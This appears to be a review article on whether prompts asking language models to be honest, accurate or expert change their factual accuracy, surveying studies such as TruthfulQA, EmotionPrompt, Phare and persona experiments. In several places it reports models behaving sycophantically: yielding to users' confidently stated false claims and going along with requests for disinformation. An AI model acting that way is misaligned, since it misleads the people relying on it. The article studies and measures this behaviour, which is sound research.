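# Does instructing a language model to be honest change its accuracy?

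## What an honesty instruction could change, and how each change is scored

People who use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often add a line asking for honesty, such as "be truthful", "you are an expert in this field", or "if you don't know, say so". Companies that build products on these models put similar lines in the text that precedes every conversation. Both usually hope to get more correct answers. Such a line might do that, but it might also make the model answer less often, or make its statements match what it already represents as true, and a single score can easily fail to distinguish these effects.

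### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is finished. At each layer, the model computes lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can record and alter.

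The probabilities depend on a vast set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, they tune the weights so that the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with four more questions, as in a quiz. Developers then train the model further on conversations and human feedback so that it treats a question as something to answer. This difference complicates testing. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested which facts a model had stored by giving it a Wikipedia passage to complete. They added a version ending in a direct question because a model trained to answer questions may complete the passage plausibly without stating the fact.

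A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. An instruction there changes the model's input but not its weights or any facts that training has stored in them. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so a line about truthfulness works at most as a clue to the kind of document it is continuing. A model trained to follow instructions has learned to act on such a line, but may not do so well.

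### What the scores count

Accuracy, as used here, is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. An abstention, such as "I don't know", counts as not correct. Accuracy when answering is the share of attempted questions that the model answers correctly. Truthfulness means avoiding false statements. TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, scores answers this way, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would be perfectly truthful and have an accuracy of zero.

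A model is honest when what it states matches what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. Its "belief" here is the answer it gives consistently when someone asks neutrally and without pressure. This working definition, which makes no claim about minds, comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which separates honesty from accuracy. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on texts in which Abraham Lincoln was the first US president. When the model repeats this, it is being honest because it is stating what it has learned, but the statement is false.

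Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. They also point out that a model can answer every question wrong and still have no calibration error, if it attaches 0% confidence to each answer.

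Studies can score hedging, which means giving an answer while expressing doubt about it, in different ways. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, sort responses to questions beyond a model's expected knowledge into abstentions, hedges, unqualified correct answers and unqualified wrong ones. One of their scores is the combined share of abstentions and hedges, and another is one minus the share of unqualified wrong answers. A hedged wrong answer lowers neither score, but a grader who checks only for the right name will mark it wrong. An instruction that only added "I'm not certain, but" to every reply would therefore raise both of these scores without improving the share of answers that grader marks correct.

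The hallucination rate, finally, is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either got wrong or abstained on. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, plots the complement, which is the share of abstentions among those same questions. Other sources define the term differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), for example, uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22% correct answers and 26% wrong ones and abstained on 52%, so its hallucination rate is 26% by OpenAI's definition and 33% by the one used here. For the older o4-mini (24% correct, 75% wrong, 1% abstentions), the rate is 75% by OpenAI's definition and 99% by the one used here.

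Papers also define "accuracy" and "honesty" in different ways. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts correct abstentions as accurate, and all 100 questions in one of its tests call for abstention, so a model that never answered anything would score 100% on that test. Yang and colleagues include abstention in honesty, calling a model honest if it answers what it knows and admits what it does not. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) also expects an honest model to point out when a question is invalid. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination. Twenty-three said that researchers should separate confident errors from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

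### Why answers go wrong

Sometimes the model lacks the fact. Pretraining picks up patterns such as spelling and often-repeated facts such as the capitals of countries, but a stranger's birthday can't be inferred from a pattern. For a simplified model of pretraining, Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors and plenty of "I don't know".

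An honesty instruction can't fix this, because the instruction contains no information about the birthday. At best, it can lead the model to abstain instead of guessing, or lead a model with a search tool to look up the date, in which case the fact comes from the search. The model may still guess despite the instruction. *Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article of the same name, describes a test in which an open-source model was asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

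In other cases the model has the fact but fails to produce it. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model, given the original passage leading up to it, reproduced it in more than half of its gradable responses. They counted it as known only if the model also passed four questions about it, two in each direction (from the band to the venue and from the venue to the band, for instance). The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them.

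An instruction could in principle help here, since the model has stored the answer and only fails to recall it. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with natural rephrasings and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. When models built for reasoning reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, and at most about a fifth of the facts they had not stored. On that evidence, "think it through first" looks more promising than "be truthful", although neither comparison tested an honesty instruction.

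A model can also repeat a popular mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not be a random guess, and cites the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. If the model has learned both the misconception and the correction, an instruction to be honest might make it more likely to give the correction. But if it consistently gives the misconception under neutral questioning, then the misconception is its belief, and complete honesty would mean repeating it.

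Finally, a model may state something it does not believe, for instance because the rest of the prompt gives it a role in which the truth is inconvenient. A request for honesty addresses this error most directly, because the model already gives the correct answer under neutral conditions and the instruction only has to outweigh whatever leads the model to answer differently. Yang and colleagues left such cases out of their 2023 study, reasoning that models rarely lie unless a special prompt or training leads them to.

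Estimates of how many errors come from missing knowledge and how many from failing to use stored knowledge differ widely. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) lists, for Llama 3 on the quiz questions of TriviaQA, 7,356 cases in which the model did not know the answer and 842 in which it erred despite knowing, about one error in ten. For GPT-5.2, Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of errors to failed recall. Part of the gap is probably real, because bigger models store more facts. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. Another part comes from how recall failure is defined, since Calderon and colleagues count a fact as a recall failure even if the model fails only one of four questions about it. Either way, the share of errors that an instruction might conceivably repair is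 larger in current models than the 2024 counts suggest.

Kim and colleagues propose testing a single wrong answer by asking the question again with paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings, none of which adds a hint. If any version produces the right answer, the knowledge was accessible; otherwise, it is probably absent or out of reach. About ten paraphrases are enough for stable labels. More variants can only move a question from "inaccessible" to "accessible", so the count of inaccessible facts is an upper bound. However, a yes-or-no question will eventually pass by chance if it is asked enough times. Among questions that did pass, the median success rate over 30 paraphrases was only 17% for the Gemma model they tested and 13% for the Llama model, so a pass doesn't show that the model reliably knows the answer. These low rates also fit the null result on phrasing,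 because individual answers can flip when the wording changes without any one wording being better overall.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that exact-match scoring can mark a valid answer wrong when the list of accepted answers omits it. An instruction that makes answers shorter or more formal could therefore raise the score without changing their content.

### Four effects and the evidence for each

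An honesty instruction could lead a model to answer more questions correctly. Accuracy over all questions would then rise, but it also rises when a model guesses instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues report an example using SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Without a scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. When the prompt said that only correct answers earn credit and told the model to always make its best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly, and left 1.5% unanswered. Accuracy rose by almost six points, while errors nearly quadrupled. To show that an instruction improves the answers themselves, a study has to look at the questions the model attempted both with and without it, and find that more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. It also has to compare the instruction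 with an irrelevant added line, because any change to the prompt flips a few answers.

An honesty instruction could also make the model abstain more often. Its accuracy when answering may then rise even if no wrong answer has become right. If the model withheld answers at random, this accuracy would stay the same, so a rise without corrections means that it withheld a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes cases where a model has the right answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty, and abstaining when uncertain would not remove these errors.

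The instruction may instead bring the model's statements closer to its beliefs. To detect this, researchers can measure the model's belief on each question under neutral conditions and compare it with what the model states under the conditions of interest, with and without the instruction. Accuracy can be a misleading measure of this change, because a model that becomes more honest gives more wrong answers on questions where its belief is false.

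The most ambitious claim is that the instruction changes what the model internally represents as true. Evidence for this has to come from activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers commonly train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read a property such as "true" or "false" from the activations. Different input text always produces different activations, so a difference alone proves little. Researchers therefore need to check whether the probe classifies a particular claim differently when the instruction is added. If the classification stays the same and only the output changes, the instruction has affected what the model reports but not what it represents as true. Researchers can also use activation steering, adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the answers change accordingly.

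### One hundred questions

A hypothetical model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and abstains on 10. With an honesty instruction, it answers 46 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 34.

| Score | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 50% | 46% |
| Accuracy when answering | correct ÷ (correct + wrong) | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Truthfulness | (correct + abstentions) ÷ all questions | 60% | 80% |
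| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions) | 80% | 37% |

The headlines "honesty prompt lowers accuracy" and "honesty prompt halves hallucinations" would both describe this table correctly. Real results look similar. When Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed, its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score per question rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when a point was subtracted for each wrong answer.

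Whether the invented instruction is worth having depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, the instruction changes the total from 50 − 40*L* to 46 − 20*L*, which is an improvement when *L* exceeds 0.2. At *L* = 1 the total rises from 10 to 26. At *L* = 3 it rises from −70 to −14, which is still below the zero a model would score by never answering. Kalai and colleagues express the penalty as a threshold, where answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). For *L* = 0.2 that is one in six, which someone might accept for help with a pub quiz but would not accept for a question about a drug dose.

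The totals don't show what the instruction did. The model may only have withdrawn answers, 4 that were right and 20 that were wrong. But the totals would be the same in a mixed case, where 10 wrong answers became right while the model withdrew 14 right answers and 10 wrong ones. To separate such cases, Yang and colleagues compare each question's result before and after a change and derive two scores. Over-conservativeness is the share of previously correct questions on which the model now abstains. It is 8% if the model only withdrew answers and 28% in the mixed case. Prudence is the share of questions on which the model now abstains, among those it answered correctly neither before nor after the change. It is 60% for pure withdrawal and 50% in the mixed case. Their honesty score averages prudence with one minus over-conservativeness, which gives 76% for pure withdrawal and 61% for the mixed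 case, even though the instruction corrected answers only in the mixed case.

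## Experiments that add truthfulness wording to factual questions

The simplest way to test an honesty instruction is to ask a model the same questions with and without it. If nothing else differs, any gap in scores beyond chance comes from the added words, though the request for honesty may have little to do with it. Added words can also make answers longer, suggest that the model is continuing a different kind of document, or invite it to abstain, and many prompts researchers have tried do several of these at once.

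### TruthfulQA and the careful professor

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and finance. They tested several models and compared prompts on the largest, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion weights. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave true answers to 94% of the questions, and answers that were both true and informative to 87%.

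GPT-3 was a base model, so each prompt was the beginning of a document. The default prompt lists six sample questions with answers, including one about the square root of a banana, answered "I have no comment". The "helpful" prompt adds a short introduction before these samples. It instructs a Professor Smith to take the questions literally, check the facts with care so as not to repeat popular myths, and answer "I have no comment" if any doubt remains. The "harmful" prompt contains three answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist, one of which recommends crystals and astrology for feeling better, and no instructions. Lin and colleagues also tried a friendly chat between two users, the opening of a blog post, and no prompt at all.

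They rated the answers themselves without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. "I have no comment" counted as true, but as uninformative if the question had an answer. A wrong answer counted as false even if the model said it was unsure, for example when guessing that people use around 10% of their brains, so the model could not raise its truth score by adding doubt.

| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative | True but uninformative |
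|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% | 5.5% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% | 11.7% |
| Chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 36.7% |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% | 1.6% |

The last column is the first minus the third. Compared with the default, the helpful prompt produced about 308 more true answers, and about 282 of them were uninformative. For example, when asked which great investments carry no risk, the model replied "I have no comment". The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 2 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, and it stayed below the share with no prompt at all. It should have risen clearly if the professor's instructions had helped GPT-3 find facts it had stored. If every informative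 answer counts as an attempt, accuracy on attempted questions improved from about 19% to 34%, because most of the answers the model withheld would have been false.

Some corrections may not show in these totals, as in the mixed case of the 100-question example, but they added little to the number of correct answers.

The chat prompt raised truthfulness by 27 points without mentioning truth, compared with 38 points for the professor prompt, so this score can rise a lot without any request for honesty. Lin and colleagues conclude that prompts had a significant impact on truthfulness but not on the share of answers that were both true and informative. The harmful prompt was an exception, cutting that share to 10.9%. Its examples of bad answers could keep the model from giving facts it otherwise stated, but none of the other prompts led it to state many new ones.

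The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions also exaggerates the helpful prompt's advantage. They tested candidate questions on this same GPT-3 model with the default prompt and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. This puts the default prompt at a disadvantage on those questions, because its own failures helped select them. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. On a graded truth score from 0 to 1, the helpful prompt leads the default by 0.38 over all questions. The fairer estimate is its lead of 0.31 over the 380 untested questions.

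Later informal tests used similar prompts on text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, with 200 of the questions. The professor prompt again led to many "I have no comment" replies, and neither that prompt nor lines such as "Let's gather all the relevant facts" clearly raised the share of true and informative answers. With 200 questions, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the tests could have missed a small gain.

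### Emotional appeals and the best of eleven prompts

Two years after TruthfulQA, *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported much better results from a technique called EmotionPrompt. The researchers wrote 11 additions to a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career" and "Are you sure?", and tested each on the TruthfulQA questions with three models. They reported average improvements of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness.

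Both figures are differences in percentage points, although the percent sign could suggest relative gains. They match the results only if one picks the best of the 11 additions separately for each model and each measure.

| Model | Measure | Original prompt | Average of 11 | Best of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | True | 75% | 80% | 87% |
| ChatGPT | Informative | 53% | 68% | 94% |
| Vicuna-13b | True | 77% | 82% | 100% |
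| Vicuna-13b | Informative | 32% | 5% | 22% |
| Flan-T5-Large | True | 54% | 54% | 77% |
| Flan-T5-Large | Informative | 42% | 38% | 48% |

Across all 11 additions, truthfulness rose by about 3 points on average and informativeness fell by about 5. No single addition produced both of the reported gains, because the best one for truthfulness was never the best one for informativeness. When the prompt also asked for a confidence score, 94% of ChatGPT's answers were informative, but its truthfulness fell to 61%, below its original score. One of the additions that made Vicuna 100% truthful left it with no informative answers.

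Picking the best of several prompts inflates the measured effect, even when none of the prompts helps. On 817 questions, the measured score of a model with a true score of 75% will typically vary by about 1.5 points by chance. The best of 11 independent tries would then beat the true score by about 2.4 points on average. The additions in this test differed by far more than that, so chance can't explain most of the spread, but picking the best one still inflates its measured effect. To estimate that effect without this bias, researchers have to choose the prompt on one set of questions and test it on another.

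ChatGPT still improved by the test's own scoring. With the original prompt, only 53% of its answers were informative, so at most 53% were both true and informative. With "Are you sure?" added, 87% were true and 67% informative, so at least 54% were both. The increase may have been much larger, but it can't be calculated because Li and colleagues report the two measures separately.

The graders were two GPT-3 models that Lin and colleagues had trained, and how much this gain means depends on how well they grade. In the original tests, the truth grader agreed with human ratings 90–96% of the time. But Lin and colleagues warn that the graders are strongly biased towards labelling longer answers as informative and get some qualified answers wrong. An addition that made ChatGPT write more could therefore raise its informativeness score through length alone. When Li and colleagues compared answers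 from GPT-4, they noticed that after an emotional appeal it used words such as "completely" where it had previously written "generally", which makes an answer sound surer without making it more accurate.

### A fact-checker prompt that produced more correct answers

The clearest positive result on TruthfulQA comes from *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which tested a prompt that told the model to act as a fact-checker, evaluate common beliefs and reason before answering. Over all 817 questions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 19.1 points (95% confidence interval 15.7 to 22.5) to 80.2%. Abstaining more often can't produce this gain, because uninformative answers don't count.

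Much of the gain probably comes from the reasoning. On the first 100 questions, the standard prompt scored 69% and a request to think step by step scored 83%. Asking the model to also consider misconceptions while reasoning didn't raise the score further (82%). The fact-checker prompt reached 93%, though with 100 questions the standard error of its lead over step-by-step reasoning alone is about 4.5 points. In a separate comparison on the first 200 questions, a version with brief reasoning gained 14 points even though its answers averaged less than half the standard length.

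This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning recovers some facts that models have stored but fail to recall directly. It doesn't fit Li and colleagues' test, where "Let's think step by step" left ChatGPT's truthfulness almost unchanged, at 76%, and lowered its informativeness from 53% to 44%. The two studies used different models and measured success differently, so we can't tell from them whether newer models simply make better use of the request.

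*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* leaves the fact-checker result out of its main comparison because the prompt may suit TruthfulQA too well. That test consists largely of questions whose popular answer is wrong, so telling the model to distrust popular beliefs gives it a hint about the answers. The same prompt could lower accuracy on a test where the popular answer is usually right, and it would have to be tried on such a test as well to find out whether it improves factual answers in general.

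Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers in 2021, so a model trained later may have seen them. A prompt about checking common beliefs might then raise the model's score by helping it recognize the test and recall the published answers, a gain that wouldn't carry over to new questions. Comparing two prompts on the same model doesn't remove this problem, because one prompt may help the model recall those answers better than the other.

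### Wording that doesn't ask for honesty

The Phare benchmark provides some of the best evidence on how much wording unrelated to honesty changes factual errors. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish. One part used questions drawn from satirical websites and similar sources to see whether a model would present invented stories as fact. They compared neutral instructions, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", with versions that asked for a short answer.

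Asking for brevity, which has nothing to do with honesty, lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. After a correction for testing many models, the effect was statistically significant in 11 of the 17. Each model gave about 430 responses under neutral instructions and 446 under brief ones. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves no room for the explanation needed to reject a false premise. A person who asks for short answers to save time or money may therefore get more false ones.

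Another part of the benchmark tested how the user's tone affected models' responses to false or controversial claims. The user introduced the claims either tentatively ("Could it be true that...") or confidently ("I firmly believe that..."). Confident wording reduced successful debunking by up to 15%, with a significant effect in 10 of 17 models. Each model's result is based on about 227 tentative and 353 confident prompts. Giskard, the company behind the benchmark, suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that training on human feedback may encourage agreement with users. It also notes that the effect isn't inevitable, since Anthropic's models and the largest Llama models resisted it.

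These scores measure something closer to truthfulness than to accuracy. For a question that someone could ask seriously, a model passed the misinformation test if it didn't repeat the satirical answer, even if its own answer was also wrong. A model could pass the debunking test by declining to discuss the claim. Three language models graded each response by majority vote, and all three came from model families that were also being tested. Le Jeune and colleagues checked about 100 outputs by hand for each part of the benchmark. This makes gross grading errors less likely, but the graders may still have treated brief answers differently.

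Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with their predecessors from about a year and a half earlier and found little or no improvement in resistance to hallucination. Reasoning models were better than other models at debunking openly stated claims, but they accepted leading questions and subtle false premises just as readily.

Instructions to be warm can also reduce accuracy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that a system prompt instructing the model to be warm throughout reduced accuracy on the TriviaQA quiz questions from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same prompt reduced accuracy on medical exam questions by only about 3%, so the size of such an effect depends heavily on the test.

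The form of a request also matters in programming. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests designed to provoke invented answers. Hallucinations were 21 percentage points more common (95% interval 8 to 34) when the request was written as documentation than when it looked like a question from a person. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models for 15%. If an honesty instruction also turned a document into a conversation, researchers could mistake the effect of the conversational form for an effect of the instruction.

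Asking a model to use facts can make it less accurate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which GPT-4o tried to persuade people. When the prompt told it to use facts and evidence, it made more factual claims, but 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. A likely reason is that a model that must supply many supporting facts soon runs out of accurate ones. Because these experiments tested persuasion, they don't show that asking for facts lowers accuracy in ordinary question answering. But "give me facts" and "say only what is true" are different instructions, and they may conflict when a prompt combines them.

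### Direct requests for truth on newer models

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, used ten instructions containing little besides a request for accuracy, such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." They first asked three open models, each with seven to nine billion weights, factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They then added a truthfulness instruction and repeated the questions that each model had answered correctly in all six attempts. Depending on the model, 4.0–5.3% of the TriviaQA answers and 8.2–11.9% of the Natural Questions answers were now wrong. One model, for instance, first correctly gave the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

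These errors don't prove that the instruction made the models less accurate overall. Simhi and colleagues used only questions with perfect scores in the first test, so scores could only fall, and they left out the questions on which the instruction might have corrected wrong answers. They also showed the models three worked examples in the first test but only one in the second.

Their prompts meant to resemble ordinary use provide a more informative comparison, with error rates of 3.7–5.2% on TriviaQA and 7.1–10.6% on Natural Questions. Compared with these prompts, the truthfulness instructions did not lower the error rate in any of the six combinations of model and question set, and raised it by at most 1.3 points. However, some of the ordinary prompts also ask for factual accuracy and tell the model not to speculate, so this partly compares one truthfulness instruction with another. Long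 and colleagues likewise found nearly equal accuracy under truthful and neutral prompts.

*Factuality on Demand* (2026) also found no reliable improvement from prompting alone. Its prompts told Mistral-7B, an open model, how factual its text should be. Without further training, the model's text wasn't reliably more factual than with a prompt that made no such request. After training on examples of different factuality levels, the model produced more factual text when the prompt set a higher level. The untrained model may have interpreted the instruction correctly without having learned how to follow it, a common limitation of small models that may not apply to much larger ones.

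Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested a "Don't Make It Up" instruction on four commercial models from 2025. They inserted invented facts into novels by Honoré de Balzac and varied the length of the text and the position of the facts. Each model took 100 quizzes of 30 questions with a standard prompt and 100 with the added instruction. Literal questions required a fact stated in the text, and inference questions required a conclusion drawn from it. Faithfulness measured how well the model avoided making things up. The arrows in the table show the change when the instruction was added to the standard prompt.

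| Model | Literal questions correct | Inference questions correct | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% | 86.5% → 87.0% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% | 74.1% → 89.8% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% | 83.2% → 82.4% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% | 86.7% → 91.2% |

For Gemini and Claude, every change was smaller than one point. Deepseek made up less, with almost no loss of accuracy on answerable questions. ChatGPT-5-mini made up much less but also missed more facts that were in the text. This tradeoff was worse with the longest texts it could take, where faithfulness rose from 73% to 90% but correct answers to literal questions fell from 89% to 72%. No model gained as much as one point on either kind of answerable question.

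The instruction forbids invention, but it also tells the model to say that it doesn't know if the answer isn't in the text. That second part probably explains much of the pattern in ChatGPT-5-mini. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* reports a similar result. An explicit instruction to abstain cut hallucinations from 30–50% to 0–6% in three older OpenAI models, but made two of them decline about 10% of the questions they could have answered. The Balzac test measures reading rather than memory, since its facts are invented and appear only in the supplied text. A GPT-5-mini model graded all the answers, including those of ChatGPT-5-mini. The 30 answers in each quiz carry less statistical weight than 30 separate tests would, because they share one text.

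### Accuracy prompts that reduce agreement with users

Requests for accuracy have had larger effects when the main problem is pressure from a user. *FIGS* (2026) tested three accuracy prompts on four assistants, including Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. One prompt was long, one had three sentences, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the third independently. In 100 simulated conversations designed to elicit sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), every prompt reduced every assistant's failure rate, by 22 to 65 percentage points. Even the smallest reduction is about three standard errors with 100 conversations per condition.

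Another 100 conversations tested for a different failure, which the paper connects with paternalism. Three of the four assistants failed these more often with the three-sentence prompt. Grok 4.6's failure rate rose from 28% to 50% with that prompt, but did not rise with the one Claude had written, which explicitly allows warmth. The Claude-written prompt reduced sycophancy by 4 to 15 points less than the long prompt did. The two shorter prompts completely replaced the original system prompt, so the comparison can't separate the effect of asking for accuracy from the effect of removing the original instructions.

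In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, an "Accuracy First" system prompt raised the honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 12.0% to 66.4%. A low score means that the model mostly goes along with requests for disinformation. An extremely empathetic prompt that didn't put accuracy first also raised the score, to 51.2%, so most of the improvement may not depend on asking for accuracy. On a separate sycophancy test, the model scored only 11.0% with the accuracy prompt, in contrast to the consistent improvements in *FIGS*. Whether an accuracy prompt reduces agreement with users seems to depend on the model and the test as well as the wording.

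## Experiments with expert and other personas

Many people give the model a role, such as "you are a physicist", instead of asking it to be truthful. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, over 90% of which contained instructions about role or identity. Guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI recommend assigning a role. If giving a model the role of a reliable speaker made it more accurate, asking it to be truthful might work for the same reason.

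### The persona hypothesis

A language model learns from text by many kinds of authors. It will predict the next word better if it can distinguish text about vaccines from a public health agency, which is mostly right, from text on a conspiracy website, which is mostly wrong. A prompt that suggests a reliable author might therefore lead to more reliable answers.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) made this idea testable. Its hypothesis is that a model infers from the context whether the author belongs to a truthful or an untruthful group, represents the result in its activations and continues the text accordingly. The model can do this only if truthful authors have something in common, such as a formal style, since no single author is right about everything. The hypothesis covers falsehoods that people write, such as popular misconceptions,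 but not facts that a model invents, such as a stranger's birthday, so it offers some hope of reducing only the first kind of error.

Their first piece of evidence comes from Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. They trained linear probes to predict, from Alpaca's activations on a TruthfulQA question alone, whether its answer would be true. The best probe reached an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65%, clearly above chance. Differences between topics can't fully explain this, because the probe also beat chance within five of the six largest categories. But questions within a topic also differ in difficulty, so the probe may have detected how hard a question was rather than what kind of author the model had inferred.

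Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca further on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 unrelated ones. This raised its truthfulness from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary quiz or search questions did not improve it. Since the training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, the model must have learned something more general. That could be a truthful persona or a habit that suits this test, where "no" is often the right answer. On 83 misconception questions from another source, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

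The third experiment used a tiny model trained from scratch on equations. Each equation began with a label for its author, and each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. When some authors in the training data were reliable on every operator, the model predicted true answers for a new reliable author, even on an operator it had never seen that author use. It did not do this when each author was right about different operators. Probes could read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever author the equation named, so the model apparently computed both and then selected one.

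If large models work the same way, a few words in the prompt might be enough to change the pick. But the tiny model received the author's identity as a label, while a chatbot has to infer it from text. Also, none of these experiments tested a persona prompt.

### Early results and the missing control

Some early tests of persona prompts looked promising. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023), models playing an expert in the relevant field did better than models playing an expert in another field. That result can't show that expert roles help, because playing the wrong expert may have made the models do worse. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and criticized several, including the 2023 paper, for not testing the models without a persona.

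*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) compared role-play with a plain prompt and found that role-play did better on most of 12 benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the role prompting the model to reason step by step. If so, the role's expertise would be incidental. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) found in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword* that role-play lowered Llama 3's performance on 7 of 12 reasoning datasets.

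### 162 roles and no average gain

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023, later updated with newer models) reports the broadest test of roles on factual questions. The researchers tried 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, using models from four families (FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5). The roles included 112 occupations, as well as relationships such as "mother" and "friend". Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others to the person it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer"). The control prompt contained only the question.

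No role did significantly better than the control across the models. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. None of the 162 roles significantly changed the accuracy of the two main Qwen models, with 7 and 72 billion weights, while more roles lowered accuracy in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one. Matching the role to the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points compared with a mismatched role. With so many questions, even this small difference was statistically significant, so the experiment would very likely have detected a sizeable average benefit.

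Accuracy did rise significantly when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after looking at the answers. But this method would produce a gain even if roles did nothing useful, so the result doesn't show that every question has a suitable expert that users only have to find.

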